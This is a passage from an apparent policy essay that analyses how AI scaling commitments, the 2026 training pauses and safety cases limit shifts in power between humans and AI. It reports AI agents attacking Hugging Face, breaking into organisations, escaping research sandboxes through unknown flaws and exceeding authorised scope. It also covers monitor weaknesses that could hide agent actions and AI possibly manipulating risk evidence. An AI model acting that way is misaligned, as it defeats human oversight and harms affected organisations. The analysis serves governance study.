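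The United States would probably struggle to make a promise not to abuse its power credible. Suppose a preventive war would lose it 1 and abusing its advantage would gain an aggressive government 10. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 1 to avoid the war, but an aggressive government would sacrifice up to 11, because it also wants to survive until it can dominate. An aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained one would make in advance, so the sacrifice would not show which kind of government made it. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least 10, and ordinary penalties look too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, foreign governments lose their leverage over a country that no longer needs them, and a financial penalty that is enormous today may be trivial to a country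 that AI has made far richer.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They admit that such schemes are far outside normal policy, and that a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force. The idea may suit a promise to limit the pace of AI development better than a promise not to use AI for conquest, because a breach of a pace limit would come before the large gain in power, when losing the chips would still matter.

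They also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of abuse instead of penalising it. The United States might build only AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or AI that refuses to use them even when its operator asks. An adversary who was sure of this would have no reason to fear abuse. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The adversary would have to check every known system and be sure that no secret one existed, and ordinary scientific work by AI could still lead to new weapons. The guarantee would also have to carry over to each new generation of AI. An AI whose goals nobody could alter would be a serious danger if those goals were wrong.

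Slower growth avoids some of these difficulties, because a country that never gains a decisive advantage doesn't have to promise not to use it. But if the United States alone slowed down, power would shift towards China, and American leaders would then have their own reason to fear the future. Patell and Guest note that reassurance needn't be permanent if the adversary expects to catch up. With a gap of six to twelve months, it might have to last only a year or so, provided the leader doesn't use its advantage to widen the gap.

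## What have scaling commitments and pauses limited so far?

AI developers have promised to hold some models back, and in 2026 two of them paused training several times. They did so to prevent misuse, security failures and loss of control, not to keep bargains with AI stable. Amodei wrote in September that developers should slow down to give risk prevention time to keep up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave much the same reason for the company's August pause. Judging these measures as limits on shifts in power is therefore a little unfair, but they are the best evidence we have of how developers behave when slowing down hurts them commercially.

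### How a scaling commitment works

In a scaling commitment, a developer publishes capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. It tests its models at set intervals to see whether they are close to a threshold. If a model crosses one, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three such policies, all of which set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are inadequate.

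Of the terms in these commitments, the interval between tests looks most like a limit on step size. The first version of OpenAI's policy required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic's 2024 revision set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months.

In the earlier illustration, where every 10 points on the Epoch index double the AI side's odds of winning a conflict, doubling effective compute raises the AI side's power from 0.10 to 0.13, and quadrupling it raises that power to 0.17. Both are well within Powell's one-step limit of 0.37 if conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes. If conflict would destroy only a twentieth, the limit is 0.16, so an interval that allows a fourfold increase is too long.

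However, a testing interval only determines how far a developer scales before testing its models again. A developer whose models pass every test may make three fourfold increases in a row, which would take the AI side to 0.42. At Anthropic's recent pace, that much growth takes about 11 months.

Anthropic's original policy also included a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer" between the tests and the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict capability that far ahead with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, which it thought posed little risk while capability was improving fairly smoothly, but it said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A limit on power would face the same difficulty, and power is much harder to measure than the capability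 Anthropic was trying to predict.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. The company responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also allowed more capability growth between them.

### Anthropic's pledge and what replaced it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

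In October 2024, Anthropic had already loosened one part of the policy that matters for power. The policy had set autonomous replication, meaning that a model could copy itself and keep running without help, as a threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic made it a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing, arguing that the abilities it had first had in mind were too modest to need the stronger safeguards. Perhaps they were, but self-copying may be one of the abilities that raise an AI's power all at once. The same revision added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI development.

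Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the industry-wide part. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic was preparing for this situation but wrote that it had not yet arisen.

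A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

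Neither covers the case that seems most likely, in which several developers are a few months apart and at least one is careless. This resembles Chadefaux's three-player game, where a side refuses a concession that would weaken it against a third party. In that case, anyone trying to predict Anthropic's pace also has to predict its rivals' pace and precautions.

Anthropic decides for itself when a model counts as highly capable. The test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. It said in August that it had not reached this threshold. METR's November estimates imply that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.6, though against a different baseline, so the threshold may not be far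 off. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had warned that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it liked.

The rewrite did add a Risk Report, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months and in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and it later did so. But others can infer very little about future growth from that freedom, since every developer has it.

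### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also links capability levels to safeguards. Its highest level for hacking ability is Critical, which a model can reach by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks without human help.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, and slowed work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began two days later, with tight limits on access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Reaching Critical therefore delayed the model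 by roughly four weeks and narrowed its use, but did not cap its capability.

OpenAI has kept a form of the pledge that Anthropic dropped, repeating in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. But in the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

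In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The document covers released models, and internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires, but the company conceded in August that it needed revising to cover training properly.

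### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one by one. On 18 August, it announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Early evidence of Astra's hacking ability had contributed to the decision, although Astra had played no part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

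Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

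OpenAI's broader pause started on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

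On 28 September, during this pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it on 18 November as an example of a model held back until it meets the company's safety standards. By 1 December, AISI had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding back one model had not stopped development of the series.

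Anthropic's six-week delay to the main training of its next model is the only one of these measures that wasn't a response to an incident, according to Amodei's account in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that research continues on a smaller scale and that Anthropic may extend the delay if the safety work hasn't produced good enough results by January. In early December, this was the only training delay still in force.

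### Five questions from the models

The bargaining models suggest five questions about any measure that might limit a power shift. The table gives rough answers.

| Measure | Limits the size of a step? | Limits speed over years? | Covers internal use and copies? | Who verifies it? | What does breaking it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original policy | Only when safeguards fall behind | No | Training, but not copies | Anthropic | Reputation |
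| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Only with a clear lead or careful rivals | No | Some internal models, but not copies | Anthropic, sometimes with outside review | Reputation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Only when safeguards fall behind | No | Training and some internal use, but not copies | OpenAI | Reputation |
| OpenAI's August pause | No | No, two weeks | Some training and tool use | OpenAI | No promise to break |
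| OpenAI's September pause | No | No, 11 days | Yes, while it lasted | OpenAI | No promise to break |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | No, one release only | No | Outside copies only | OpenAI | No promise to break |
| Anthropic's paused environments | No | No, several weeks | Some training only | Anthropic | No promise to break |
| Anthropic's delayed training | No | No, at least six weeks | One internal model | Anthropic | Some embarrassment |

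The policies require safeguards but don't limit the size of each gain in capability. Safeguards that reduce a model's chance of taking over can still limit a shift in power if they improve as fast as AI capability. These include isolating models from the internet, monitoring what they do and restricting their access. OpenAI's changes since July are mostly of this kind. Filters that stop customers from getting help with biological weapons protect the public but hardly affect a model's chance of taking over.

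Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covers both kinds. For example, once AI can greatly speed up research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

None of the pauses was long enough to slow capability growth much. OpenAI's two halts to training add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, a year's growth would have taken about 7 per cent longer. But other work continued, and when OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, most of the freed computing went to other models.

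Anthropic's six-week delay also does little to meet the cumulative condition in the example where the AI side's power rises from 0.10 to 0.60 in a year. Adding six weeks to that year lowers the cumulative figure from 0.470 to 0.467, but a deal can survive only if the figure is at most 0.25. If every generation brought the same delay and otherwise took four months, growth would slow by about a quarter. The rise would then take 16 months, but it would have to take nearly 11 years for a deal to survive.

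On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which might affect speed over a longer period. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, explains that OpenAI would set them largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced.

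Internal use now gets more attention. Since August, OpenAI has monitored all tool use by Astra, including inside the company. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. With a fixed supply of chips, this means about a sixth fewer copies, which is a small limit on the size of the AI workforce. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring. This may have been Anthropic's most useful step for a deal, because it came before the model got access to the company's systems, which gives a model much of its power.

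Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it poses significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. By Anthropic's count, Claude does none of the company's research fully autonomously yet, so a model could do a great deal of that research without triggering the minimum. Anthropic's policy comes closest to measuring power in its threshold for sabotage, which depends on what an AI can do, how heavily people rely on it, and how much access it has. But the policy doesn't limit the number of copies or their access.

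Verification is mostly internal. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and can publish its disagreements, but it can't stop the company from going ahead.

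Even this limited role can be valuable. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

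A company that breaks one of these promises risks its reputation and little else. The earlier calculation of when a promise about pace enforces itself assumed that others punish a breach. But Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause and explained why, after its board had approved the change, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement. If customers and regulators go on trusting a company that revises its promises this way, the company loses almost nothing, however closely they watch. An open revision is much better than a secret breach, but a promise that a company can withdraw at will is weak evidence of how fast capabilities will grow five years from now.

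Laws may eventually discourage companies from weakening their scaling commitments. GovAI notes that such frameworks have become a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, and OpenAI's legal framework is narrower than its voluntary one, so a company could weaken a voluntary promise about pace without breaking the law.

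The pauses were not promises, and each ended when the company was satisfied with its own repairs, so they are better evidence of willingness than of commitment. OpenAI did accept what it called great cost and delays to its research, without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a rule that would apply before a release decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries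 such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already covered decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it.

The proposal's main strength is its timing. A developer that has to make its case partway through a training run can stop while the model is still weaker than it would become and before the model has access to anything important. The AI side then has less reason to resist, as with any early halt.

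The proposal is a weak limit on step size, though. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A developer could satisfy all three without saying how much more powerful the run would make the model. The AI side's power could then grow by any amount, provided the developer argued convincingly that it could contain the result. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, so the developer's argument is likely to be least reliable for the largest steps.

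Safety cases would slow growth only through the time they take to prepare. If each one delayed a four-month generation by six weeks, growth would slow by the same 25 per cent as before. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, and if they also wrote the safety cases, the delay could shrink to days. Anthropic warns in version 3.0 that once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, people must consider that it may have manipulated the evidence. A safety case that a misaligned model helped to write could be worse than none, because it would give people false confidence.

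The rule would cover models before release, which most earlier measures did poorly. It would apply to reinforcement learning, but not to the main pre-training run that Anthropic postponed or to running more copies of a finished model. OpenAI seems to address part of this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

In other industries, a regulator often reads the safety case and can refuse permission. At OpenAI, the company's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may not be enough, since METR and Redwood found ways around the company's monitoring in their pilot review.

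It is also hard to say what would count as breaking the rule. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" when it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By 18 November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. But it can decide how good a case has to be, and lower the standard if a rival pulls ahead. If a government or an independent body judged the cases instead, a developer that trained without an accepted one would at least be breaking a rule set by someone else.
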